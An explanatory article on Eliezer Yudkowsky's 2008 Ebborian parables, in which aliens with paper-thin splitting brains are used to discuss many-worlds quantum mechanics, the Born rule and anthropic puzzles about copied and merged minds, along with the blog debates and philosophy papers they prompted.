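# The Ebborians: Yudkowsky's parable of splitting minds and many-worlds probability

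## The quantum problem and the blog dispute behind the stories

The Ebborians are a fictional alien species whose brains are flat, paper-like sheets. They reproduce by splitting. The brain divides into two thinner sheets, each a working brain, and the Ebborian stays awake throughout. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, invented them in April 2008 for two linked stories on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

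The first story, *Where Physics Meets Experience*, appeared on April 25. Its central question is when exactly one Ebborian becomes two people. Readers of LessWrong, which later took over Yudkowsky's posts, ended their summary of the story with this question when they reread the series in 2012. The second story, *Where Experience Confuses Physicists*, followed on April 26. In it the whole planet splits, often unevenly, and the Ebborians want to know why the chance of finding oneself on one side is proportional to the square of that side's thickness.

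Both stories belong to a long series in which Yudkowsky taught quantum mechanics to non-physicists and argued for the many-worlds interpretation. The planet's thickness represents a quantity in real physics. Yudkowsky told commenters that he wanted to give the Ebborians a puzzle that was different from ours but just as bizarre, and that he was not suggesting quantum physics happens in a fourth dimension.

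### Amplitudes, worlds and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every possible configuration of a system, where a configuration specifies the positions of all the particles. An amplitude can be pictured as an arrow, since it has both a size and a direction. If two routes lead to the same configuration, their arrows add, an effect physicists call interference. Two equal arrows pointing in opposite directions cancel. Probabilities cannot cancel, because a second way for something to happen never makes it less likely, so amplitudes cannot simply represent ordinary ignorance about where a particle is.

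Suppose a particle could be to the left or the right of some line, with amplitudes in the ratio 2:1. (Position is continuous, so strictly there are two lumps of amplitude with the same shape, the left one twice as tall.) The Born rule, which the physicist Max Born proposed in 1926, turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their sizes. The squares here are 4 and 1, which sum to 5, so the particle is found on the left with probability 4/5 and on the right with probability 1/5. In a thousand runs of the experiment, a detector will find it on the left about 800 times. No one in this dispute doubts that the rule works.

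What happens at the detector is where the interpretations part ways. Yudkowsky's *On Being Decoherent* (2008), which came out the day after the second story, goes through the measurement step by step. With the 2:1 amplitudes put in, the change looks like this:

Sensor-ready × (2·Left + 1·Right) → 2·(Sensor-left × Left) + 1·(Sensor-right × Right)

This step requires only that quantum evolution is linear, meaning that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each state would become on its own. Before the measurement, the state was a product of one factor for the sensor and one for the particle. Afterwards it no longer factors that way, and physicists call the sensor and particle entangled.

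A display showing "left" and a display showing "right" differ in the positions of an enormous number of electrons, photons and molecules. For the two parts of the state to interfere again, all those particles would have to end up in the same places in both parts, which Yudkowsky likens to unscrambling an egg. This loss of interference is called decoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* describes it as the suppression of interference through a system's interaction with its surroundings, a process that physicists model with equations and assign time-scales to.

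When a person reads the display, the same step applies again, because people consist of particles too. The state then has one part in which the person has seen "left" and another in which the person has seen "right". The traditional account adds a collapse at about this point, in which one part disappears and the other remains. The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work, leaves out the collapse. Both parts continue as worlds, each behaving almost as if the other were absent. Nobody sees a blur of both readings, because the brain that registered "left" and the brain that registered "right" no longer affect each other.

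With a collapse, 4/5 is the chance that the left part survives. Without one, both parts certainly survive, so it is unclear what the 4/5 means. Counting worlds does not help, since there is one of each, which would suggest 1/2. Colin Bruce's popular book *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) describes this as the one acknowledged problem at the heart of many-worlds. Bruce points out that a coin toss hides the problem, because a tree with two equal branches looks right for two equal chances. But a photon hitting an angled sheet of glass can have any probability of reflection, such as 1/7, depending on the angle. Drawing one branch thicker than the other does not solve the problem, because nobody on a branch can detect its thickness.

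In *The Born Probabilities* (May 1, 2008), Yudkowsky restated the puzzle without aliens. Quantum evolution preserves the total of the squared amplitudes, so the particle's 4:1 ratio carries over to the two much larger parts that contain the sensor, the experimenter and everything else. These squared sizes are the weights of the two worlds. The Born rule then seems to be about which world you will find yourself in, and hardly about the particle, yet you will be in both worlds. Yudkowsky said that he did not know what the probabilities are probabilities of, and that the problem was open.

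Why the weights are squares is a separate question, and it has a fairly good mathematical answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that once the evolution of the state has singled out the sum of squares, it is pretty much the only thing that could sensibly govern the probabilities. In the 2:1 case, suppose probability went with plain size, giving 2/3 and 1/3, and the right-hand world then split evenly in two. Each half would have an amplitude of 1/√2, or about 0.71, because their squares must add up to 1. The sizes would now total about 3.41, and the left-hand world's share would drop from 0.67 to 0.59, although nothing had happened to it. With squares, the total is 4 + ½ + ½ = 5 and the left-hand share stays at 4/5. This shows which number to use if we want a probability, but it doesn't explain what someone who is about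 to see both outcomes has to be uncertain about.

### Porter's demand for an exact moment

The first story came out of a dispute about whether there are definite worlds at all, a more basic question than probability. Mitchell Porter, a frequent commenter on Overcoming Bias, had been pressing the issue in the comments on a Hanson post about philosophers. Yudkowsky copied one of Porter's comments into the discussion below the story and explained that he had written part of it to address Porter's position.

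Porter's argument starts with the number of worlds. There is supposed to be one world before decoherence and many afterwards, which requires a jump from one to more than one. But decoherence is gradual, with no sharp line between before and after, so Porter asks where exactly the jump happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that each air molecule bouncing off the sensor's display cuts the interference between the two parts to 90 percent of its previous level. After ten molecules, 35 percent of the original interference is left, and after a hundred, about 0.003 percent. After a thousand, the fraction left has 45 zeros after the decimal point. The interference never reaches zero, and nothing in the equations justifies saying that there were two worlds from the 63rd molecule onwards rather than from the 62nd.

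Yudkowsky accepted the premise. His April 29 post, *Decoherence is Pointless*, treats decoherence as continuous, like everything else in quantum mechanics. The question was not new either. *The Many-Worlds FAQ* (Price 1995) already had separate entries on when worlds split and how many there are.

The first reply Porter got was that the exact moment made no difference to the argument in the papers under discussion. He agreed, but said the issue still had to be faced. Hanson offered the usual defence of fuzzy boundaries, that ordinary things have them too, and observed that any exact moment of birth or death would be arbitrary. Porter thought this defence failed for worlds because they contain observers. You exist and you know it, he argued, and that fact does not depend on where somebody sets a threshold. On many-worlds you are one of many copies, each as real as you are, so there must be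 a definite number of copies. Since each copy has its own world, he concluded, there must also be a definite number of worlds, and a theory that leaves the number vague is incomplete at best.

A commenter using the name Unknown gave the reply that people tend to remember, crediting the idea to Hanson. When one galaxy slowly pulls apart into two, there is a time when it is clearly one galaxy and a later time when it is clearly two. There is no instant at which one became two, but astronomers do not conclude from this that their theory of galaxies is incomplete.

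Porter replied by supposing that every galaxy has a single central singularity. When one galaxy becomes two, there is one singularity at the start and two at the end, so one cannot say that there was no particular moment when the second appeared. He said an observer in a world is like that singularity, so anyone who places an observer in each world cannot be vague about what a world is.

This is a good answer if minds resemble singularities, which have no parts and so cannot be halfway to being two, but that resemblance is what's in dispute. Someone who thinks a mind is a pattern of activity in a brain, which has many parts, will say that two patterns can be partly distinct, and that minds are therefore more like the galaxies.

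Unknown also challenged the first step. He argued that certainty does not require sharpness, since one can be quite sure that a man is bald without having an exact definition of baldness. Porter replied that baldness is a vague property of a man whose existence is not in doubt, whereas here the existence itself was supposed to be vague. That reply has some force. But somebody is certainly looking at the display throughout the thousand collisions. Around the 63rd, it is unsettled whether that somebody is one person or two, and being sure of your own existence does not seem to settle it. Porter's argument also needs the premise that the number of minds is a whole number at every instant, which he mostly took for granted.

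Another commenter in the thread, sympathetic to Porter, pointed out that reasoning about what an observer should expect requires knowing which observers exist and in what proportion. Unknown agreed that the proportion matters but denied that it requires a count, since 50 to 100 is the same proportion as 100 to 200. Weights supply such a proportion, 4:1 in the example, and it stays the same however finely one slices the worlds. This would defend the Born rule against Porter's objection if somebody could explain why a weight should work like a number of observers.

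Porter aimed his objection at many-worlds, but the difficulty may not be unique to quantum mechanics. The physicist Max Tegmark (2009), in *Many Worlds in Context*, argues that only a small fraction of the usual objections to Everett are specific to quantum mechanics, and that the most controversial issues all arise in settings unrelated to it. Yudkowsky had already used the Ebborians, whose brains split without any quantum mechanics, to suggest the same about Porter's objection.

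Porter was not persuaded, and in 2011 he returned to the subject on LessWrong with *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds*, a criticism of a school of thought associated with Oxford. By his account, that school accepts that worlds have no definite number and derives the Born rule from how a rational agent would act, rather than by counting events across worlds. He was blunter in *A case study in fooling oneself*. A reader had asked how many worlds an experiment with unequal probabilities produces, and another had replied that this has no exact answer, just as there is no exact number of ink blots in a messy picture. Other readers admired the reply as a neat way to expose a wrong question, but Porter called it a way of dismissing a question and fooling oneself in the process.

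### Who the Ebborians are

Several of the Ebborians correspond to real people. Each of these names joins the first two letters of a surname to the first two of a given name. A reader, Mike Blume, posted a list in the comments on the second story, using a simple letter cipher so that others could still guess, and Yudkowsky confirmed that Blume had identified them correctly.

| Ebborian | Person | Who that is |
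|---|---|---|
| Po'mi | Mitchell Porter | the commenter who asked for an exact moment |
| De'da | Daniel Dennett | philosopher of mind |
| Yu'el | Eliezer Yudkowsky | the stories' author |
| Ha'ro | Robin Hanson | economist and fellow blogger |
| Bo'ma | Max Born | physicist who proposed the Born rule |
| Ev'Hu | Hugh Everett | physicist who originated many-worlds |

Another reader noticed that De'da would fit the physicist David Deutsch just as well. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the suggestion had merit, though he had meant Dennett. Blume could not match Nharglane of Ebbore, the gathering's courteous moderator, to a real person.

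The characters are sketches, so they are poor evidence of what these people thought. In the second story, Bo'ma tries out several theories, some of them silly, that should not be attributed to the historical Born. Ev'Hu makes a two-sentence argument that Po'mi immediately rebuts. Ha'ro is closer to his model, since Hanson (2003) did propose, in *When Worlds Collide*, recovering the Born rule by counting only the worlds that larger ones do not disrupt.

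Po'mi's position differs widely from Porter's, which affects how one reads the first story. Po'mi asks when one consciousness becomes two and insists that there must be a fact about it. Porter went much further. In the comments, Yudkowsky challenged him either to say when a splitting Ebborian becomes two people or to deny that an Ebborian could be conscious at all without new physics to settle the matter. Porter chose the second option. He wrote that consciousness needs the right physical basis and is not computation that could run on any material. He thought this basis very probably involved quantum effects in the brain that biologists had yet to find. An Ebborian brain, with its charges running along conductive paths in a sheet, would not obviously qualify.

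## The first story, April 25, 2008: when does one mind become two?

The story opens with the Ebborians celebrating what they believe is a complete theory of physics, one that predicts what every instrument will read in every experiment. Po'mi interrupts with a question he thinks the theory leaves unanswered. When an Ebborian divides, at what exact moment are there two conscious people instead of one?

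Yudkowsky designed the Ebborian brain to make it hard to avoid the question of when one mind becomes two. The brain is a sheet that computes only in two dimensions, so every layer runs the same program, and splitting the sheet into two thinner ones damages nothing. Each thinner sheet then grows until it can divide again.

De'da won't call this a question, since no experimental test depends on the answer. He also doubts that it makes a difference to experience, because an Ebborian knows it has finished dividing when it looks over and sees its other self, long after its brain has split. When Po'mi presses him, he adds that the split is fast, with the charges moving as a whole one instant and separately the next. Po'mi objects that for many picoseconds (trillionths of a second) the two halves are close enough for the charges in each to tug on the charges in the other, so during that time they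 are not quite one computation and not quite two.

De'da says that his challenge stands. Dating the split a picosecond earlier or later would not change the result of any outside experiment or what any Ebborian feels. He concludes that the question is meaningless, and that Po'mi only asks it because he pictures consciousness as a rock that must be in one place at a time. Po'mi answers that we invented physical theories to explain our experiences, so we can hardly keep the theories and call experience meaningless.

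A reader of the story proposed putting an electrode on one half of the sheet, sending in a train of pulses during the split, and asking the Ebborian who ends up with the other half how many pulses it felt. The pulses would get fainter as the tug weakened, so the count would depend on how faint a pulse an Ebborian can notice. The test would show roughly when the halves stop affecting each other, but the dispute is about whether a second mind begins at that point.

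The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked through nearly the same case two years earlier, in *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006). He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program. He first pictures a plane running down the middle of every wire, which changes nothing. He then slides an insulating sheet in along that plane, and finally pulls the two halves far apart. Bostrom places the doubling at the insulation step. Before it, current could get around a blockage in the upper half of a wire by crossing into the lower half. Afterwards it can't, and each half would respond to its own inputs.

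But if the insulation leaks, so that each component lets signals across with some probability, there is no sharp point at which one computer becomes two, and Bostrom accepts that the number of minds can be a fraction. A mind in this in-between state would not notice anything odd. There would just be more experience of the same kind, as there is more pain when two people have identical headaches than when one does. Bostrom doesn't dismiss the matter as De'da does, because if somebody copies a brain in severe pain, it matters morally whether there is now more pain in the world.

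On this view, an Ebborian in the middle of dividing might be about 1.5 people, and Po'mi is wrong to assume that the number must be whole. Bostrom allows that one could instead call the number indeterminate, in which case he treats fractions as a way to make the concept more precise where it is too vague to give an answer.

### The coin and the sleeper

Yu'el tries to find something that does depend on the number of minds. Suppose someone anaesthetises an Ebborian, which shuts the brain off completely, then tosses a coin and splits the sleeper in two only if it lands heads. Yu'el asks how strongly the sleeper should anticipate seeing heads.

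Copy counting gives 2/3, since two future selves would see heads and one would see tails. If heads means a split into 512 parts, the answer rises to 512/513, or 99.8 percent. De'da says 1/2 in both cases. But if 2/3 is right, the moment of splitting matters after all. Wake the sleeper halfway through a heads split, and the answer is 1/2 if there is still one person and 2/3 if there are already two. (Bostrom's fractions would fill the gap smoothly: with 1.5 people on heads and one on tails, the answer is 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent.)

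What the sleeper should expect beforehand and what the waker should believe afterwards are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Everyone agrees that before the anaesthetic, the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. If a hundred Ebborians go through the procedure, about fifty coins land heads, producing a hundred wakers, and about fifty land tails, producing fifty. About two wakers in three have a coin showing heads, so a waker who hasn't looked yet has some reason to say 2/3. But waking up was certain in advance and gave the waker no new information, so it's unclear why the probability should change. The sleeper could also say 2/3 beforehand, but would then expect to see heads with probability 2/3 while believing that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2.

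This closely resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem in philosophy. Researchers put Beauty to sleep, toss a coin, wake her once or twice depending on the result, and erase her memory of each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin gave the two-waking result? "Thirders" say 2/3, leaving 1/3 for the other result, and "halfers" say 1/2. Beauty can look forward to both of her wakings because they come one after the other in a single life. The two Ebborians wake at the same time in different heads, so nobody lives through both wakings, and Yu'el's version raises a question about anticipation that Beauty's doesn't.

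The halfer's answer is less safe than it looks. Suppose the 512 selves on heads wake in numbered beds, and the single self on tails wakes in bed 1. A waker then finds that he is in bed 1, which would be true of only one self in 512 on heads, but of the only self on tails. A halfer who updates in the ordinary way now gives heads a probability of 1/513, so his bed number has made him almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. A copy counter in the same bed goes back to 1/2.

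The philosopher Adam Elga defended copy counting in 2004, arguing that someone who wakes as one of several duplicates should divide belief evenly among them. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) objects that a step in his argument is circular. In that step, a coin toss decides which of the duplicates wakes, and Elga assumes that a man who falls asleep knowing the coin's chances should wake with the same degree of belief about how it landed.

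Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, mention the Ebborians and add a bystander to the coin toss. Freya and Wigner fall asleep in the same laboratory. If the coin lands heads, an experimenter turns Freya into M copies, while Wigner stays single. Spreading belief evenly gives Freya a probability of M/(M+1) for heads and Wigner 1/2, although they have the same information and will see the same coin. Jones and Müller prove that three assumptions cannot all hold. The first is the even spreading. The second is that learning which copy you are should not change your predictions if every copy faces the same procedure. The third is that you may adopt the confident prediction of somebody who has your information and your theory. Someone who keeps the first two must accept that Freya and Wigner disagree about the coin even though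 neither has made a mistake. De'da refused to answer 2/3 because it leads to "paradoxical and ill-defined issues", and he seems to have been right about the paradox.

Yu'el's next case avoids this trouble because the number of selves no longer depends on the coin. He will split De'da into 16 parts, three of which will wake in red rooms and 13 in green. De'da says he anticipates green with near certainty, and red too, since he will have selves in rooms of each colour. Yu'el objects that no one will see both colours at once, so it ought to make sense to ask which De'da anticipates more.

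He then adds a fair coin flip. Heads gives 3 red rooms and 13 green, and tails gives 13 red and 3 green. De'da wakes in a green room. A given self gets a green room with probability 13/16 on heads and 3/16 on tails, so the probability of heads is now 13/16. Halfers and thirders agree on this, since there are 16 selves either way.

De'da will bet at those odds but doesn't accept that he is estimating anything. Some of his selves will be wrong whatever rule they follow. If each bets that its own colour is the common one, 13 win and 3 lose however the coin lands. Suppose each self buys a ticket that pays a dollar if its colour is in the majority. At 81.25 cents a ticket (13/16 of a dollar), the sixteen selves together spend 13 dollars and collect 13 dollars, so any lower price is a good deal for the group. To bet this way, De'da needs only to care about his future selves and choose one policy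 for all of them.

He adds that if the odds are supposed to depend on the details of the splitting, they really depend on how the bookmaker counts Ebborians. In the 512-part split, for example, if the bookmaker sells a ticket on heads to everybody who wakes, 512 tickets win on heads and one loses on tails, so the fair price is 512/513 of a dollar. If the bookmaker takes one bet per coin toss, the fair price is 50 cents. The coin is the same in both cases, and the betting doesn't show which number is the "real" probability.

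Yu'el sees the point but can't make himself believe it. He says that if three of him were going to wake in red rooms and a billion in green, he would expect green just as he expects not to win the lottery.

### Thick selves, thin selves and merging

Yu'el also finds the worst problem for his own view, which arises if split brains can fuse again. In his example, he wakes as 500,000 thin selves in green rooms and 3 much thicker selves in red ones. The green selves have slightly different experiences, which they soon forget. Then the 500,000 fuse into one Ebborian and the 3 fuse into another.

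The result depends on whether we count copies or weigh them by thickness. Yu'el doesn't say how thick each group is in total, so suppose each has half the thickness of the original sheet. Each green self is then one millionth as thick as the original, and each red self is one sixth as thick.

| Rule | Share for green before merging | Share for green after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Copy counting | 500,000/500,003 (99.9994%) | 1/2 |
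| Weighting by thickness | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who counts copies and recounts after the merge drops from near certainty to 1/2, although no green self has turned red. Someone who refuses to recount must give nearly all of the anticipation to one of the two remaining Ebborians. Yu'el notices that you could then "win" any lottery that splits you into pieces, just by having your winning part sliced very finely for a while.

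Weighting by thickness blocks the trick, because cutting a sheet into more slices doesn't make it any thicker. But Ebborian brains also grow. If a sheet splits evenly and someone feeds the green half until it is three times as thick as the red half, the green half's share goes from 1/2 to 3/4. A possible fix is to set each self's share at the moment of the split and ignore later growth. The weight would then depend on a brain's history rather than its current thickness.

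A more basic worry is why thickness should matter to a mind at all. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom gives it no role until something divides the brain. He holds that an uncut wire supports one stream of experience, however strong its signals are. A LessWrong user called Manfred took up the question in *How many people am I?*, which starts from the Ebborians. He imagines assigning half of each of his brain cells to "Manfred One" and the other half to "Manfred Two". Both halves go through the full pattern of his thoughts. If each half counts as a person, there is no reason to stop at two, and a bigger head holds more people, so he should expect to wake up with a gigantic head.

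Manfred thinks two common-sense ideas conflict. Every Ebborian seems to be equally one person, which makes thickness irrelevant. But the amount of experience never seems to jump while an Ebborian divides, which suggests it was proportional to thickness all along. He sides with the first idea on causal grounds. Differences between copies in separate bodies persist and lead the copies to say and do different things, whereas diffusion wipes out any difference between Manfred One and Manfred Two. He adds that he is "not very sure".

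One commenter replied that real neurons cut in half would not fire, because the channels in their membranes need the full voltage. That is a fair point about humans, and it is why Yudkowsky needed aliens. Another said that the whole puzzle comes from an undefined "I". Manfred answered that anyone who reasons from the fact of their own existence is already using some definition, whether or not they spell it out. His causal test seems right only up to a point, since the dividing halves gradually lose their influence on each other, and with it their ability to erase each other's differences. The test can show that a thick Ebborian is one person, but it can't identify Po'mi's exact moment when one mind becomes two.

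### The lottery in "The Anthropic Trilemma"

In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky rebuilt the merging puzzle with a conscious computer program, which is easier to copy than a sheet. You are the program, and you buy a ticket in a billion-to-one lottery and have yourself suspended before the draw. A quantum process draws the winner, so every ticket wins in some world. If you lose, you wake as normal. If you win, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, runs them for ten seconds while they enjoy having won, and then merges them into one.

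A one-in-a-billion chance of winning, multiplied by a trillion copies, gives the winners a thousand times the weight of the single loser. If you count copies, you should therefore be 99.9 percent sure that you will see a winning screen when you open your eyes. After the merge, you can't tell how many processors you ran on, so you carry on as a winner.

Yudkowsky listed five responses and was unhappy with all of them. One is to accept that the trick works. You could then use a little spare computing power to steer your future into whichever world you like, and nobody else could ever detect it.

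Bostrom gave a different answer when Yudkowsky put the problem to him: expect to have won after five seconds, and expect to have lost after fifteen. This respects the number of copies at each time but breaks the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, and someone who has lost will still have lost. The chance of being a winner at fifteen seconds should therefore be

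(1 × 0.999) + (0 × 0.001) = 0.999

while Bostrom's answer makes it about one in a billion.

You could also give up the idea of a personal future. In five seconds there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, but on this view it is meaningless to say that the present Yudkowsky will continue as one rather than the other. This removes the lottery puzzle, but it also removes any selfish reason not to jump off a cliff, because someone else will hit the ground.

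Or you could deny that extra copies add any experience. Yudkowsky thought this would fail in a very large universe, where stray matter occasionally forms, by chance, a brain with any possible experience (physicists call these Boltzmann brains). If the number of copies doesn't matter, a rare experience counts as much as a common one. The trick may still work if each copy sees a slightly different scene and forgets the difference before the merge, because there would then be a trillion different experiences for ten seconds.

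His last option was that quantum splitting doesn't have the problem. If a quantum process splits you into a trillion branches, they share the original weight between them, and merging them gives back the same total. Weighting by thickness works the same way as long as no one's brain grows. But a computer's owner can add processors or move them from one mind to another, and Yudkowsky couldn't see what rule would keep the total fixed there.

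One reader argued that merging a trillion people into one amounts to destroying all but one of them, because each contributes only a trillionth of the survivor. On that view, the chance of being a surviving winner falls back to one in a billion. Another reader pointed out that the merge is optional, since the winner could spend the money on computers and keep all the copies running in step forever. That seems to me a reason to doubt the copy counting itself, which gives the strange result before anybody merges.

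Wei Dai, who had been thinking about such problems since at least 1997, made the most thorough proposal in the replies to *The Anthropic Trilemma*. He thought anticipation was an adaptation to a world without copying and would misfire once copying became possible. He preferred updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy whose overall results it likes best, taking all its copies into account, without asking which copy it is or what it will see next. De'da's bets in the coloured rooms work in much the same way.

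A later commenter on LessWrong gave an argument that supports the same conclusion. You are about to be split into two copies, A and B. A will get a button. If A presses it, A will be tortured; if not, B will be tortured for longer. Before the split, you want A to press the button. But if A anticipates its own future in the usual way, it won't press it, and your plan will fail because of a change of mind you could predict.

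Wei Dai did not think UDT settled the matter, because people's preferences are largely about what they will experience, and there is no obvious way to translate those preferences into a form UDT can use. Suppose you will be tortured in an hour and could spend that hour making copies of yourself who will be spared, so that you anticipate the torture less. UDT can't be used to decide whether you should until someone specifies how much each copy's experiences are worth. Twelve years later, Wei Dai wrote that he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

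Yudkowsky also objected to replies that reduce anticipation to what you care about. He could resolve to care only about the versions of himself who win the lottery, and he would still wake up and see the losing numbers. Some rule seems to govern what he sees next, whatever he cares about. A commenter answered that natural selection fixed which future people we care about, so we can't change it by resolving to, and asked Yudkowsky what would feel different if that were the full explanation. I find no reply in the debate that names such a difference.

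### Whose problem is it?

Yu'el has a reason to keep anticipation regardless of how it feels, because he needs it to test theories against his experience. Suppose someone claims that the universe consists of random experiences, with brains briefly forming out of dust and going through every possible sequence of sensations. Some brain in that universe has exactly Yu'el's orderly experience. If he isn't allowed to count or weigh experiences, this theory predicts his evidence with probability 1, just as well as science does. He therefore needs some way of saying that versions of himself who are about to experience something disorderly, such as sprouting wings, are rare.

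Bostrom makes the same argument with a measurement. The background radiation left over from the early universe is about 2.7 kelvin, but in a big enough universe somebody will misread it as 3.1. Our reading of 2.7 is evidence only because far more observers get that reading if it is correct, and that requires identical experiences to count separately.

The argument shows that we need some kind of weighting, but that alone isn't a reason to keep the concept of anticipation. A commenter on the story suggested talking only about how frequent each experience is. That would work if anyone knew how to measure the frequency. Yu'el admits he counts copies without knowing exactly what a copy is.

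Po'mi thinks he has won, because physics must be incomplete if it doesn't specify how many experiences there are or how much weight each one has. Yu'el replies that the split-brain puzzles would be just as baffling in a universe with much simpler laws, all of them known, so the trouble can't come from ignorance of the laws. He compares it to not knowing why a native plant called the sharkra blooms when it does, which is a gap in biology. A listener asks whether he now believes that some facts about consciousness would remain unexplained even if we had all the physical facts. He says no, because we can imagine that we know everything physical about an Ebborian without actually having that knowledge in mind. If we did have it in mind, the answer might be obvious.

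Mitchell Porter rejected the idea of mind behind this, because he thought consciousness needs the right physical basis. He argued that whether a lump of matter is performing a given computation depends on how an observer groups and interprets its physical states, while whether it is conscious doesn't depend on any observer. So even a computer that simulated a conscious brain exactly need not be conscious. His point about interpretation is a real problem for anyone who counts copies, because they need to know which lumps of matter are running the program. It is weaker as support for his own view, since he had no worked-out account of what the right basis is.

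Jones and Müller agree with Yu'el about what physics leaves out but disagree with him about who should supply it. In another of their thought experiments, a machine copies Freya, one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one, and the machine then erases both memories and merges the copies. Classical physics can describe every step from outside, yet Freya may assign any probability from 0 to 1 to waking in the green room without contradicting any prediction that outsiders could check.

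Jones and Müller don't want physicists to leave this to philosophers of mind, because cosmologists already rely on an answer. Some cosmologists count copies when they reject models of the universe in which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, on the ground that we would then probably be Boltzmann brains. Jones and Müller describe another rule, which favours futures that continue the regularities in an observer's past data. Under this rule, Freya should expect an ordinary future even in such a universe. Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) likewise treats the question of what you should believe you will experience next as a real one, though some call it a non-question.

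Yu'el sees "no work here for physicists, at all". Po'mi then reminds him that the whole planet of Ebbore keeps splitting too, and asks why the chance of finding oneself on one side should be proportional to the square of that side's thickness.

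## The second story, April 26, 2008: why the square of the thickness?

Po'mi can tell when the planet is about to split and how thick each side will be. He can't predict which side he will find himself on, but over a great many splits he has found himself on the thicker side about 4 times in 5 when the thickness ratio was 2:1, and about 9 times in 10 when it was 3:1. If the chances were proportional to thickness, they would be 2/3 and 3/4, and Po'mi has far too much data for the difference to be luck. The odds he observes match the ratios of the squared thicknesses, 4:1 and 9:1.

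De'da objects that Po'mi found himself on both sides every time. To avoid this problem, Ha'ro suggests saying that Ebborians find themselves in a world where the splits they remember obey the squared-thickness rule. De'da is delighted, but Yu'el asks what they should expect from a split that hasn't happened yet, such as a 100:1 split.

Ha'ro's wording has another weakness, which nobody in the story mentions. Ten 2:1 splits in a row produce 1,024 sides, each with a different record of ten results. The thicker side comes up exactly 8 times in 45 of those records and exactly 5 times in 252. If every side counts equally, a record with five is far more common than one with eight, but if we weight the sides by squared thickness, the 45 have 30 percent of the total weight and the 252 have under 3 percent. So the claim that "we" live in a world that obeys the rule already relies on the rule.

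De'da then reminds Yu'el of his own principle that probability is in the mind, since it describes partial information. Yu'el accepts this, but he wants his information to be about something. He can calculate the probability to five decimal places and check it by experiment, but he can't say what it is a probability of, because he knows he will end up on both sides.

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), the philosopher of physics David Wallace calls this the incoherence problem and distinguishes it from the quantitative problem of why the number should be the square. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) makes the same distinction. The Ebborians' proposals often address only one of the two problems.

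### Originals, information and degrees of reality

Bo'ma answers that it is the probability that your original self ends up on that side, and that the other person is just a copy. The crowd groans, because the Ebborians once fought the "Identity Wars" over this. Yu'el says there are two originals. Bo'ma replies that his theory predicts every experiment correctly.

Yu'el points out that one step in the theory is unnecessary. Bo'ma squares the thickness, calls the result the chance of receiving the original, and then uses that same number as his prediction. He would make the same predictions without the middle step. The step also doesn't explain why the original doesn't always go to the thicker side, or why the chance isn't proportional to the thickness rather than to its square.

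In real physics, Bo'ma's idea resembles theories in which only one history happens. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (Baxter 2026) describes two of them. David Bohm's pilot-wave theory adds particles with definite positions, which the quantum wave guides. The GRW theory, named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, changes the equations so that the wave collapses spontaneously. Bohm's theory is the closer match, since no part of the wave disappears and only one part contains the particles. But it also has an equation for how the particles move. If their starting positions follow the squared-amplitude rule, the equation ensures that their later positions do too, so the only thing left to explain is why they started that way.

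Bo'ma next proposes that thickness is partial information about who we really are, and that we find out when the world splits. Yu'el objects that Ebborian physicists treat thickness as a physical quantity, putting it into wave equations and taking its derivatives. He adds that it should be easy to set up a case where the supposedly hidden answer depends on which question we ask, so it couldn't have existed beforehand.

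Bo'ma drops the idea at once, but some physicists do hold that the quantum state represents somebody's information. Yu'el's second objection resembles a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. They proved that one can't assign every quantum measurement a result in advance if each result must stay the same no matter what else one measures with it. This rules out a simple list of hidden answers, but some views that treat the state as information don't need such a list.

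His last proposal is that the square of the thickness measures how real something is, and that you are more likely to find yourself on the thicker side because there is more reality there. Yu'el starts to object, stops, and then works out the main argument of the story.

It depends on Yudkowsky's Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a conscious person but without experiences. It therefore says and writes the same things about consciousness as that person does. Yudkowsky thinks zombies are impossible. If they were possible, our experiences would play no part in causing what we say about them, and our descriptions would be right only by a remarkable coincidence.

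Suppose someone outside the universe (the Flying Spaghetti Monster, in the story) has a complete mathematical model of Ebbore. The model contains every side of every split and every note that anyone writes there. It doesn't specify how real each side is, so the outsider needs an extra postulate saying that each side's reality is proportional to the square of its thickness. If we change the postulate from the square to the cube, the Ebborians should find themselves on the thicker side of a 2:1 split 8 times in 9 instead of 4 times in 5. But nothing physical would change. The same 1,024 sides would exist after ten splits, with the same records in the same notebooks, and no outsider could discover which postulate was true. What people typically experience would change without affecting anything that anyone says or does, as with zombies.

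De'da calls this a crushing objection, but Yu'el begins to doubt it. Most people think a world can be fully described and still not exist, which makes its existence an extra fact outside the description too. The philosophers in a nonexistent world would "write" the same papers about their experiences as those in an existing one. If the principle rules out degrees of reality, it seems to rule out this difference too, and then it makes no sense to say that a world might have had exactly our physics but not existed.

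A listener asks whether Yu'el has just solved the mystery of the First Cause. Yu'el says no, because he can tell when he has solved a mystery, and he is still confused. Bo'ma then asks why existence can't come in degrees if it can be an extra fact.

Wallace has some sympathy for a similar position. Squared amplitudes already satisfy all the mathematical rules for probabilities, and he thinks one might as well ask why the quantity that represents length in Newtonian physics "is" length. But the comparison doesn't fully answer Yu'el, because changing the lengths in a model of the universe would change how its rods and planets behave, while changing only the degrees of reality would not.

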